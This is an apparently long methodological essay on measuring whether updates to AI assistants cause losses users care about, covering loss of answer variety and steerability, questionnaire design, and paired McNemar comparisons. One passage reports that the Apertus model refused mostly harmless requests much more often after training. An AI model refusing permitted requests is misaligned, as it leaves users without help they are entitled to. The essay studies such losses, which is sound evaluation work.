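That study kept a symptom or impact if at least 70 per cent of participants rated it 7 or higher. With users of an AI assistant, the same rule could drop an outcome that a minority depends on. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are blind, and all of them give a 7 or higher to answers that work well with a screen reader, as do 30 per cent of the other 950. Only about 34 per cent of the panel would then have rated the outcome that highly. To avoid dropping it, the evaluator could keep any outcome that reaches 70 per cent within a group named in advance, though the list would be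 longer.

Users may also value consistency, which isn't a quality of any single answer. Kirwan, Newman and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Patient Perspective on Outcomes in Rheumatology* that patients might welcome fewer unpredictable swings in their disease even if the total amount of disease stayed the same. Users might likewise welcome fewer unpredictable swings in how well an assistant works. An average score would not show whether an update had made the assistant more erratic.

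However, people can't rank a loss they can't notice. A parent who asks for a bedtime story sees only one and can't tell that thousands of other parents got nearly the same one. Evaluators have to predict such losses from research on how training works.

### How training can remove an acceptable answer

Reinforcement learning usually has two aims, to raise the reward and to keep the model from moving too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the model that balances these aims best:

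new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after calculating the right-hand side for every answer, one rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The number β sets how hard training pushes. A higher β means a weaker penalty for leaving the starting point. (Some researchers use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, which reverses its meaning.)

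Suppose a model gives each of two acceptable answers, A and B, 50 per cent of the time. Raters slightly prefer A, which earns a reward of 1.0, while B earns 0.9. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × 0.1), which is about 2.7 when β is 10 and about 148 when β is 50.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.950 |
| β = 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.973 |
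| β = 50 | 99% | 1% | 0.999 |

A developer watching the average reward sees steady improvement while B almost disappears. The reward is calculated for one answer at a time, so it doesn't increase when a good alternative remains available. Even if A had started at only 20 per cent, a β of 50 would have raised it to about 97 per cent. The small difference in reward might reflect only a slight majority among the people whose preferences trained the reward model.

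Real training only approximates this formula. If A and B earned exactly the same reward, the formula would leave them at 50 per cent each. The losses to look for are therefore in areas where several answers are good but raters mildly prefer one, such as tone, the shape of a story, or advice on questions where people's values differ.

### Losing the ability to change on request

A strong default may not matter much if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They define steerability as a model's ability to adopt a perspective on request, and they tested whether training a model towards one perspective damages that ability.

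The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained some copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side and other copies towards the opposite side. They then tested the models on questions they had kept out of training, which included every question about work and family. Sometimes they gave no instruction, and sometimes they told the model which value to follow.

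With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when given no instruction. With more training, they became worse at following an instruction to take the other side, and eventually gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers requested. The same happened with two preference-learning methods, and the decline was worse at higher values of β. When the models answered in their own words, the decline came later, and some versions could still argue for a view they no longer chose in the multiple-choice test.

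When Dierking and colleagues asked the models which answer matched the requested value, the models increasingly couldn't tell, so their failures to follow the request mostly weren't refusals. The researchers then gave the final Llama-3.1 versions a little extra training on this recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the models largely kept their trained default. Some of this recovery may have come from the similar wording of the two tasks, but the result suggests that developers can repair much of the damage without giving up the default they wanted.

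Dierking and colleagues caution that their setup doesn't represent deployed models, whose training usually combines many aims. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a particular update has reduced steerability, but has good reason to test whether it has. The list should have separate items for how the assistant behaves without instructions and how it responds when asked for something different. The second item is especially important when a developer responds to complaints about tone by telling users to adjust the settings.

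### Losing variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced how the variety of a model's answers changes during post-training, using Olmo 3, an open model family that includes a saved copy from every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

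| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early fall in Think's variety to its fine-tuning examples, which came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those sources, because Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model. The percentages also measure the total change from the base model, so they don't show how much variety a user would lose between one update and the next.

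Their results for short stories are the most worrying for anyone who relies on preference tests. A language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Yet variety in meaning fell by 63 per cent, and the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. In a side-by-side comparison, each reader would see a better story but couldn't tell how similar it was to the stories other readers got. Counting different words would have been even more misleading. Think's stories became much more varied on that measure because the model used a richer vocabulary to tell much the same story.

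Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety differently. They showed a base model several answers to the same prompt and calculated how well it could then predict the next one, adjusting the measure so that gibberish wouldn't count as variety. In the older OLMo-2-7B, variety fell at every stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues had found a slight recovery at that stage in Think. The two studies, which used different models and measures, both found that post-training as a whole reduces variety, but their results differ on how much each stage contributes.

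Developers of reasoning models often use a metric called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Many take a high score at a large k as a sign that the model still has several ways of solving problems. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, show why it can't establish this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

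and nothing in the formula depends on how the correct answers differ. Suppose two models each solve a problem half the time, one always by the same method and the other by five different methods. Both have a pass@8 of 99.6 per cent.

Rath and colleagues also tested this in practice. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics using either GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions.

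| | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Correct at least once in 8 attempts | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Correct at least once in 32 attempts | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Share of three-word phrases in correct solutions that are distinct | 0.436 | 0.512 |

GRPO's correct solutions were about 15 per cent less varied than the other method's, but the two methods scored almost the same with 8 or 32 attempts. With a single attempt, GRPO scored higher. A student who wants one right answer would reasonably choose GRPO, but someone who wants to see several approaches might not.

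The model was very small, and the variety figures come from only two training runs per method. Rath and colleagues also note that other researchers have found GRPO to increase some measures of variety in larger models, so the direction of the effect is unsettled. The formula applies in either case. Their experiment also shows why the starting version should be tested. On harder problems, GRPO beat the other method on single attempts, but neither was significantly better than the starting version, so GRPO's advantage there came from losing less performance.

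### Letting the recipient set the standard

Some benchmarks judge work by whether the person who has to use or maintain it would accept it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares that standard with automated tests. It uses SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix a real problem in open-source software and a program tests the result. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

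About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge (add to the project). METR had allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency by also giving them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these, so METR counted 68 per cent as a score of 100 per cent. A model whose fixes they approved 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent.

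Some rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. METR found that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also produced more fixes that passed but that maintainers said didn't work properly, an increase that the pass rate alone would not have shown.

Human programmers can normally respond to comments on their work, but the models had only one attempt. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. METR claims only that the test scores overstated how useful the models' work was, not that the models could not meet the maintainers' standard.

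Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the same standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which includes whether the change breaks anything and whether it follows the project's conventions. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition calls the new version its "best attempt yet to evaluate user experience". The tasks are larger and more varied, and a solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

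Cognition also trains models, and in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) it promoted its latest one with a score from its own benchmark. Seven weeks later, the model looked much worse on the new version of that benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
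| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition's model fell from third of these six to last, and the company deserves credit for publishing the result. The harder tasks may have exposed a weakness, or SWE-2's training may have suited the older tasks particularly well. Either way, the ranking depended heavily on the choice of tasks and criteria, which a vendor made even though maintainers wrote the criteria.

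The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, goes beyond programming. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the start, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A new model could still be worse at some kinds of project even when the overall score rises this much, so an evaluator looking for losses would need the results for each project.

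Professional work suits this approach because it has an identifiable recipient with fairly settled standards, though a maintainer who wants tidy code and a customer who wants a working program by Friday may judge the same fix differently. When someone asks an assistant for advice or practises a language with it, the user is the recipient and the only person who can write the checklist.

### Losses that somebody wants

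Developers can fairly object that post-training is partly meant to remove certain behaviors, such as explaining how to build a weapon or praising bad business plans. If an evaluator counted every loss as damage, a developer could improve its score by making the model less safe.

A single drop in variety can also contain both welcome and unwelcome losses. Karouzos and colleagues separated them on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety first among all the answers and then among the correct ones. The loss is welcome if a model's answers become more alike only because it makes fewer mistakes. Less than 10 per cent of the lost variety was among correct answers on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. This method doesn't work for stories or advice, where no program can check which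 answers are correct, so people have to decide which losses they mind.

Whoever decides which changes count as losses should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company whose new model turns out colder can say that it wanted a more professional tone, and a critic can object to any change at all. The evaluator could ask the developer, a panel of users and outside experts to mark in advance whether the loss of each outcome would be unwanted, intended or disputed. It would then publish who chose what. The experts would speak partly for people who don't use the assistant but could be harmed by its misuse. If there was any disagreement about an outcome, it would be marked as disputed. The entries below are invented.

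| If the new version does less of this | Developer | Users | Outside experts | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to make a weapon | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Answers harmless questions about chemicals | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted |
| Writes stories that differ from one another | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted |
| Argues for a political view on request | Intended | Unwanted | Disputed | Disputed |
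| Talks like a close friend | Intended | Unwanted | Intended | Disputed |

The weapon and chemistry questions need separate rows because the same training can affect both. A single row called "refusals" would have let the developers of Apertus count their model's much more frequent refusals of mostly harmless requests as a gain in safety. Default views and steerability need separate rows for the same reason. A developer may have good reasons to make a model cautious about politics by default, but those reasons don't automatically justify making it unable to present the other side when a student asks.

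The evaluator would then count only unwanted losses against an update. For intended losses, the evaluator would check whether the reduction happened and whether it spread to neighbouring requests. Disputed losses should be reported separately, with each group's position beside the result, without adding them to a total. If the update causes a loss that nobody had listed, the evaluator can still report it, but should say that it was marked afterwards and add it to the list for the next update.

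## Writing and testing the questions put to users

Suppose an evaluator's list of things an update shouldn't make worse includes help with long pieces of writing. The evaluator now needs questions for users that will show whether the update made that help worse.

A thumbs-up isn't enough because it records only a user's first reaction, not what they wanted, how many attempts the answer took, or whether they could use it.

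### What a satisfaction rating misses

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects some of the missing information. To report a ChatGPT conversation, a user fills in five fields: a short description, the purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation, and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers then retrieve the full conversation and store it with the user's answers.

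They tried this for two weeks with 26 students at one university in the north-eastern United States, who submitted 206 reports. Some links had stopped working, which left 194 reports from 25 students. Two researchers independently read the student's stated purpose and notes, then the conversation, and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating indicated that the student hadn't achieved the goal.

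Students' mean satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 45 conversations (23.1 per cent) failed. Students gave a rating of 1 or 2 to only about 12 conversations, so at least about 33 of the failures got a 3 or higher. They also rated help with programming slightly above planning and advice (4.16 against 4.00), even though programming conversations failed more often (32.0 per cent against 11.5 per cent). With only about 25 conversations of each kind, that mismatch could be chance.

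Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0 per cent of the time, 2.5 times the rate for single exchanges (12.0 per cent). Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty, not engagement. Their conclusion is a useful warning to companies that treat more use as success, but 70 per cent of the longer conversations succeeded, and hard tasks probably take more messages whatever the assistant does. Evaluators therefore can't rely on message counts instead of asking users. One student sent 16 follow-ups, gave a rating of 4, and noted that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time, a problem that nothing in the conversation revealed.

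The 23.1 per cent comes from conversations the students chose to report, so it is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. The researchers had asked them to pick conversations worth reflecting on and to leave out sensitive ones, which means health and family troubles would tend to be missing. The researchers also designed the form without involving the students, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

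To measure updates, the form would also need a field for the model version and a direct question about whether the student got what they needed. Without that question, the researchers had to infer failure from remarks such as a complaint that some writing "still sounded very AI". In 11 of the 45 failures, they could tell that the student was dissatisfied but not why.

### A questionnaire for long pieces of writing

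"Help with long pieces of writing" is still too vague to measure, and a vague outcome lets people pick a convenient definition once they have seen the results. Clinical trials have the same problem. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying et al., 2026) lists six elements of a complete definition. Ying and colleagues refined the guidance by applying it to 3,424 outcomes from 225 randomly selected trials. The six elements transfer easily to AI.

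| Element | Example for long writing |
|---|---|
| Outcome domain | Help with long pieces of writing |
| Specific measurement | Question 6 in the questionnaire below |
| Specific metric | The answer itself, not the change since an earlier answer |
| Cutoff | "Used it with small changes" or better |
| Variable type | Categorical (usable or not) |
| Time point | Seven days after the conversation |

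The full questionnaire might have six questions, all about one recent conversation.

| | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did you want the assistant to do? | In the user's own words |
| 2 | How much of that did it do? | None, some, most, all |
| 3 | How many times did you have to repeat something you had already told it? | Never, once, two or three times, four or more |
| 4 | How much of the text sounded the way you wanted? | None, some, most, all, doesn't apply |
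| 5 | How long did you spend fixing the text? | No time, under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, more than an hour |
| 6 | (A week later) What did you do with the text? | Used it as it was, used it with small changes, used it after large changes, didn't use it because it wasn't good enough, no longer needed it |

The user's purpose comes first because it is the standard for question 2. Ideally, users would state their purpose before they see the answer, since a fluent answer to a slightly different question may change what they remember wanting. Questions 3 and 5 ask about events and time, which people can report more consistently than general impressions.

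A product team might easily ask users, "How satisfied are you with the improved clarity and accuracy of the assistant's writing lately?" The word "improved" suggests the answer. "Lately" could mean today or the past three months. A user who hasn't checked the facts can't judge accuracy. The question also covers two qualities at once, so a user who got a clear text full of errors and one who found the text mediocre in both respects might both answer "neutral". Splitting the question in two would solve only this last problem.

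FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the agency's guidance on choosing and developing measures of patients' health, warns against such double questions. It also says that answer options shouldn't overlap, and that each step between them should be a real difference that people can recognise. FDA generally advises against asking people to mark a point on a line, partly because the line's length may vary between screens.

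The evaluator should report the six answers separately unless there is good evidence on how users weigh them. The FDA distinguishes two situations in which adding answers into one score might make sense. In the first, all the answers reflect one underlying thing, as difficulty with walking a block and with climbing stairs both reflect the mobility of someone's legs. In the second, the items together define the thing, as washing, dressing and eating make up basic daily living, and whoever adds them up has to justify how much each one counts. Long writing is closer to the second case, because an assistant can remember every instruction and still write in the wrong voice.

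### Testing the questions before relying on them

Medical researchers test a questionnaire before they trust its results. Besides the FDA's non-binding guidance, which became final in October 2025, they can use the COSMIN standards for judging patient questionnaires. Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024) present the current version in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, which they revised using their own experience, discussions and two studies of expert opinion. The standards are therefore informed professional judgement and don't prove experimentally that a questionnaire which meets them will give the right answer.

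Researchers start by checking that people understand the questions. In a cognitive interview, someone answers a question, then explains how they understood it and chose their answer. The FDA recommends writing down the intended meaning beforehand so that interviewers can compare it with each person's interpretation. It also recommends including people with a range of reading and number skills. For question 3, one user might count every correction as a repetition, while another counts only instructions typed twice. If several people count every correction, the question needs an example.

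The same interviews can show whether the questions cover what matters. A novelist might point out that the questionnaire has no question about whether chapter 9 contradicts chapter 2. The evaluator then has to add one or admit that the measure doesn't cover plot consistency.

Next, people should give similar answers when nothing has changed. In *The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version*, Kawaguchi, Azuma and colleagues (2018) tested a translated questionnaire on the side effects of cancer treatment. Eighty patients answered some of the questions on two consecutive days. The average intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people and not from inconsistency, was 0.63. Some researchers want at least 0.7, but the team accepted 0.6 as good because chemotherapy patients'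 condition can change overnight.

A past conversation doesn't change, so inconsistent answers about it are easier to interpret. The evaluator can ask users about the same conversation twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers. Even a reliability of 0.63 would be adequate for comparing large groups. The noise in one person's score would be √(1 − 0.63), or about 0.61 standard deviations, which is too much for judging a single user. Averaged over 400 people, the noise falls to 0.61/√400, or about 0.03.

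Answers can be consistent and still wrong, so researchers also compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire. Kawaguchi and colleagues compared theirs with an established cancer questionnaire. Their questions had correlations of 0.56 to 0.76 with its questions on the same subjects, and generally lower ones with its questions on other subjects. For question 3, the evaluator could count in the transcript how often the user repeated an instruction. That count should correlate more strongly with the answers to question 3 than with those on voice. The correlation doesn't need to be very high, and if it were perfect, the count could replace the question. The FDA notes that correlations shrink when most scores fall in a narrow range. That is likely here if AI users are as generous as the students, who rated 80 per cent of their conversations 4 or 5.

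Finally, scores should change when what they measure changes. About a week after the first questionnaire, Kawaguchi and colleagues asked 100 patients whether they had become better or worse, and the scores changed in line with their answers. AI evaluators can run a stronger test because they can cause the change. Through a model's API, they could delete the first half of each conversation before the model answers, and have volunteers use this damaged assistant for practice tasks. The volunteers' answers to question 3 should get much worse. If they don't, a later finding that an update caused no loss of memory would mean very little.

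FDA advises against trying out a new questionnaire in the trial that will decide a drug's approval, because by then it may be too late to fix. AI evaluators should likewise finish testing their questionnaire before an update arrives, and they won't have time to start again for each one. FDA runs an optional programme for approving measures for wider use. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) lists review times of three, six and ten months for the programme's three stages, a total of 19 months. OpenAI, by comparison, updated GPT-4o five times in a year. An AI evaluator needn't copy FDA's procedure, but does need a questionnaire that can stay the same through many updates. In FDA's view, even changing the period people are asked to recall from one day to seven may create a new measure.

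### How large a loss matters

With enough users, an evaluator can detect a loss too small for anyone to care about. Medical researchers therefore look for the minimal important difference, the smallest change in a score that matters to the people affected. FDA uses a similar idea, the "meaningful score difference", in guidance from April 2023 that it still listed as a draft in April 2026.

The usual method is to have patients fill in the questionnaire twice and also say whether they have become much better, a little better, a little worse and so on. Researchers then look at how much the scores changed among people who gave each answer. For AI, suppose users record how many minutes they spend fixing each piece of writing, before and after a change to the assistant. The evaluator then asks the users whether the work has increased and whether the difference matters to them. The results might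 look like this (the figures are invented).

| User's own judgement | Average change in fixing time |
|---|---|
| No change | +1 minute |
| A little more work, but it doesn't matter | +4 minutes |
| A little more work, and it matters | +9 minutes |
| Much more work | +25 minutes |

The minimal important difference here is about 9 minutes. People vary, so FDA recommends using a range, which here might be 6 to 12 minutes. If an update added 15 minutes, with a confidence interval of 13 to 17, most users would probably regard the loss as important. If it added 2 minutes, with an interval of 1 to 3, the loss would be real, but the average loss would be too small for most people to mind.

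An average of 2 extra minutes could mean that one user in ten spent 20 extra minutes and the rest spent none, so the evaluator should also report how many users lost more than the threshold.

FDA doesn't accept a statistical threshold, such as a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, as the sole basis for deciding which changes matter, because such a threshold leaves out patients' own views. It also warns that the threshold may depend on where people started and on whether they got better or worse. For example, nine extra minutes is a lot to someone who used to spend five minutes but not to someone who used to spend two hours.

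People asked how much something has changed may answer based on how things are now, so a user who had a bad morning with the assistant may say that it has got worse since last month. The FDA suggests using several reference questions, including one about the problem's current severity, asked at each time point, which doesn't rely on memory of the earlier state. An AI evaluator could also show users pairs of texts that need different amounts of fixing and ask which differences would bother them. Whichever method the evaluator uses, it should set the threshold with different users from those who will judge the update, and publish it before the results.

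### Asking again a week later

Question 6 could catch losses that nobody notices on the day, such as references that don't exist or a summary that leaves out a spreadsheet. A week is long enough for many essays and reports to reach a reader, but a job application may need a month and a recipe only an evening.

The main problem is that many people won't reply. Suppose an evaluator writes to 1,000 users, 500 answer, and 80 per cent of those say they used the text. If everyone who didn't answer had thrown it away, the true figure would be 40 per cent. If they had all used it, the figure would be 90 per cent. The evaluator would do better to choose 200 users at random and put more effort into reaching them. If 180 replied and 80 per cent of them had used the text, the true figure for those 200 would be between 72 and 82 per cent.

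Filling in missing answers with people's earlier ones would be a mistake. The FDA gives the example of a patient who reports little difficulty walking across a bedroom but leaves the question about jogging blank. It would be wrong to assume that jogging is also easy for that patient. Similarly, someone who was pleased with a text on Monday may have found it useless by Friday.

The delayed answer also depends on things other than the assistant. A manager may cancel the report, which is why the options include "no longer needed it", or a user may hand in a poor text because the deadline has come. The delayed answer can therefore supplement the immediate ones but can't replace them.

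### Burden and language

Each extra question reduces the number of replies, and probably the care people take in answering. Ojewale and colleagues put their form in the browser to save effort and encouraged students to report at least one conversation a day. One report a day from each student would have produced 364 reports, but they received 206, even though participants could win one of six $50 gift cards. Kawaguchi and colleagues used only 39 of the original questionnaire's 124 items to limit the burden on patients.

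An AI evaluator can save more effort by asking each user about only one or two conversations a month and giving different users different sets of questions. Choosing the conversations at random would also reduce the selection problem in the student pilot. Ojewale and colleagues suggest running random and voluntary reporting together so researchers can compare the failure rates. Users would have to agree to the random sampling in advance and be able to withhold any conversation.

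A questionnaire only in English would miss many of the people an update affects. Speakers of different languages may also understand a translated question differently, so Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the Japanese version with Japanese patients although the English one had already done well. The FDA recommends following good translation practice and, where doubts remain, checking statistically whether groups answer differently for reasons unrelated to what the question measures. AI evaluators could give speakers of each language an assistant with the same deliberate fault and see whether their scores fall by similar amounts. Until then, comparing an old and a new version of the assistant among speakers of one language is safer than comparing scores across languages. The form should also work with a screen reader so that blind users can answer it.

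### Letting a language model read the free text

If thousands of users answered, Question 1 and any comment boxes would produce far more text than people can read. The two researchers in the student pilot read all 194 conversations, but nobody could do that for every update of a popular assistant. A language model could sort this text cheaply and in many languages.

A model is best suited to sorting the reasons users give into groups, such as forgotten instructions, wrong tone and invented facts. It shouldn't be used to override their answers to question 2, where they have already said whether they got what they wanted, just because the conversation looks successful. The groups should include "can't tell", since even people reading closely could not explain 11 of the students' 45 failures, and a model forced to choose would assign a cause without evidence.

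Errors are most dangerous when their rates differ between the versions. Suppose the old and new assistants each fail 20 per cent of the time, but the model doing the sorting misses 10 per cent of the old one's failures and 30 per cent of the new one's, perhaps because the new assistant apologises more smoothly. The measured failure rates would be 18 and 14 per cent, and the evaluator would report an improvement that hadn't happened.

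If a model classifies users' comments, two people should also independently classify a random sample for each version of the assistant and each language, without knowing which version the user had. The evaluator can then measure how often the model's classifications match theirs, and whether they match less often for one version. The model should not come from the developer whose update is under test, because it may miss the same problems as the assistant. It should also stay the same throughout the comparison. If its errors differ between versions by more than the loss the evaluator hopes to detect, the evaluator will have to base the estimate on a sample classified by people instead.

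## Comparing the old and new versions, with a worked example

Once the questionnaire has been tested, the evaluator can ask users to compare the old and new versions of an assistant. The most useful design is a blind paired comparison, in which each user gives both versions the same task and judges the two answers without knowing which version wrote each one.

### How the comparison works

Users bring tasks from their own work and lives. Before seeing any answers, they write down each task's purpose, for example "an email that gets my landlord to fix the boiler this week". The evaluator's software sends the task to both versions with the same system prompt, settings and earlier conversation. It then shows the answers as A and B, in random order because people may judge the first answer they read differently. Users judge each answer separately against the stated purpose rather than picking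 a favourite.

The French government already runs a similar comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026). Visitors type whatever they like, and two unnamed models answer side by side. Visitors can continue the conversation, react to single messages and vote for the conversation they prefer, and then learn which models they were talking to. The site also suggests prompts, but visitors use these for less than 6 per cent of queries, so people seem quite willing to bring their own tasks. An evaluator testing an update would need to replace the vote with two separate judgements. The evaluator should also keep the versions' names secret until the study ends, or users could learn to recognise each one.

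Testing models on people's own versions of a task can change which one wins. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and 86 per cent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They then rewrote programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, the win rate in a comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B went from 3 to 77 per cent, which reversed the result. Rewording the problems without personalising them left it at 6 per cent. The study doesn't show which model real beginners would prefer, because none of them judged these answers and both models were also among the judges.

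### Why not an A/B test or a survey?

In an A/B test, each person sees only one version, so differences between the people and between their tasks also affect the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who sit different exams. If one scores 50 per cent this year and the other scored 60 per cent last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap is much better evidence that one student is stronger if both answered the same questions.

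*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb compares two ways of ranking its listings by mixing results from both into the list that a single visitor sees. This paired comparison needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test with similar statistical power. An AI evaluator shouldn't expect to save nearly as much, because Airbnb is counting bookings, which are rare. Airbnb still runs A/B tests on the rankings that do well, to find out what happens when visitors see only the new one. AI developers have the same reason to keep their A/B tests, since a paired comparison can't show whether people come back next week.

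A before-and-after survey is cheaper than either. The evaluator asks users in May how well the assistant works, and asks again in June, after an update. But between the surveys, students may have started their exams, the developer may have changed the system prompt, and users may have read that the new version is worse. Users also know which version they are rating. If a developer withdraws the old version without warning, a survey may be the only option left. It can still show that something is wrong, but not that the update caused it.

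### A worked example

In this invented example, users bring 1,000 tasks, 200 of them creative, such as stories, poems and speeches. For each task, they judge whether each version's answer did what they wanted.

| Tasks | Both succeed | Only old succeeds | Only new succeeds | Neither succeeds | Old success rate | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 740 | 60 | 90 | 110 | 80% | 83% |
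| Creative (200) | 110 | 34 | 10 | 46 | 72% | 60% |
| Other (800) | 630 | 26 | 80 | 64 | 82% | 89% |

The success rate rises by 3 points overall. To find out whether this could be luck, the evaluator can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The 850 tasks on which both versions succeeded or both failed give no information about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the versions were equally good, the other 150 tasks would split like coin tosses, with about 75 going each way. Here they split 90 to 60. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference divided by the total:

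(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900/150 = 6.0

If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014), so the improvement is probably real.

But the new version fails on 60 of the 800 tasks on which the old one succeeded, a loss of 7.5 per cent. More than half of these losses are on creative tasks, where the success rate falls from 72 to 60 per cent. McNemar's statistic for the creative tasks is (34 − 10)²/44, or 13.1, which would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.0003).

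In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon adapted McNemar's test to check whether compressing a language model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. One compressed version of a small Llama model scored 0.79 points lower than the original across 25,282 questions. Treating the two scores as independent made the uncertainty look too large to draw a conclusion, but comparing the models question by question left almost no doubt that the compressed one was worse.

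The test has several versions, and the choice between them can matter for small groups of tasks. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared them in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and recommend either the ordinary version used here or one called mid-p over the "exact" version, which is too cautious. If an update loses 9 tasks in a small group and gains 2, p is 0.035 with the ordinary test, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.065 with the exact test, so only the exact test would put p above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

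### Naming the groups beforehand

The creative result is convincing only if the evaluator decided to look at creative tasks before seeing the answers. If an evaluator checks 20 independent groups of tasks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. The simplest correction is to divide the 0.05 cutoff by the number of groups, which gives 0.0025 for 20 groups, and the creative result would still pass. But no such correction helps if the evaluator invents a group after seeing which tasks failed.

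*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models in orthodontics, used a less severe correction called Holm's method. It tests the smallest p-value against the strictest cutoff, then relaxes the cutoff for each one after it. Kübler and colleagues instead find the group with the worst apparent drop, then simulate how large the worst drop among that many groups would be by chance. They found this more sensitive than pooling all the tasks when only one group had declined. In the worked example, pooling would hide the creative loss because the total went up.

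The groups should reflect what users would mind losing. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that companies building products on someone else's model should sort their tests by kind of risk and set a pass mark for each. For example, a company might require 95 per cent of its database code to pass, but every piece of structured data to have the right format. They tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured output varied more from model to model. With so few prompts, this is only a demonstration, and they say they set their thresholds by intuition.

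An evaluator should also fix the decision rule in advance. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes one such rule. Before generating any replies for the final comparison, the developers decided that the new model had to beat two earlier versions by at least 10 points of net preference, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. An evaluator looking for losses could, for example, commit to reporting one if success in any named group falls significantly and by more than the minimal important difference.

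### When one user brings many tasks

McNemar's test treats every task as a separate piece of evidence. But if ten novelists each bring 20 creative tasks, and the new version handles one novelist's style badly, her 20 tasks are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

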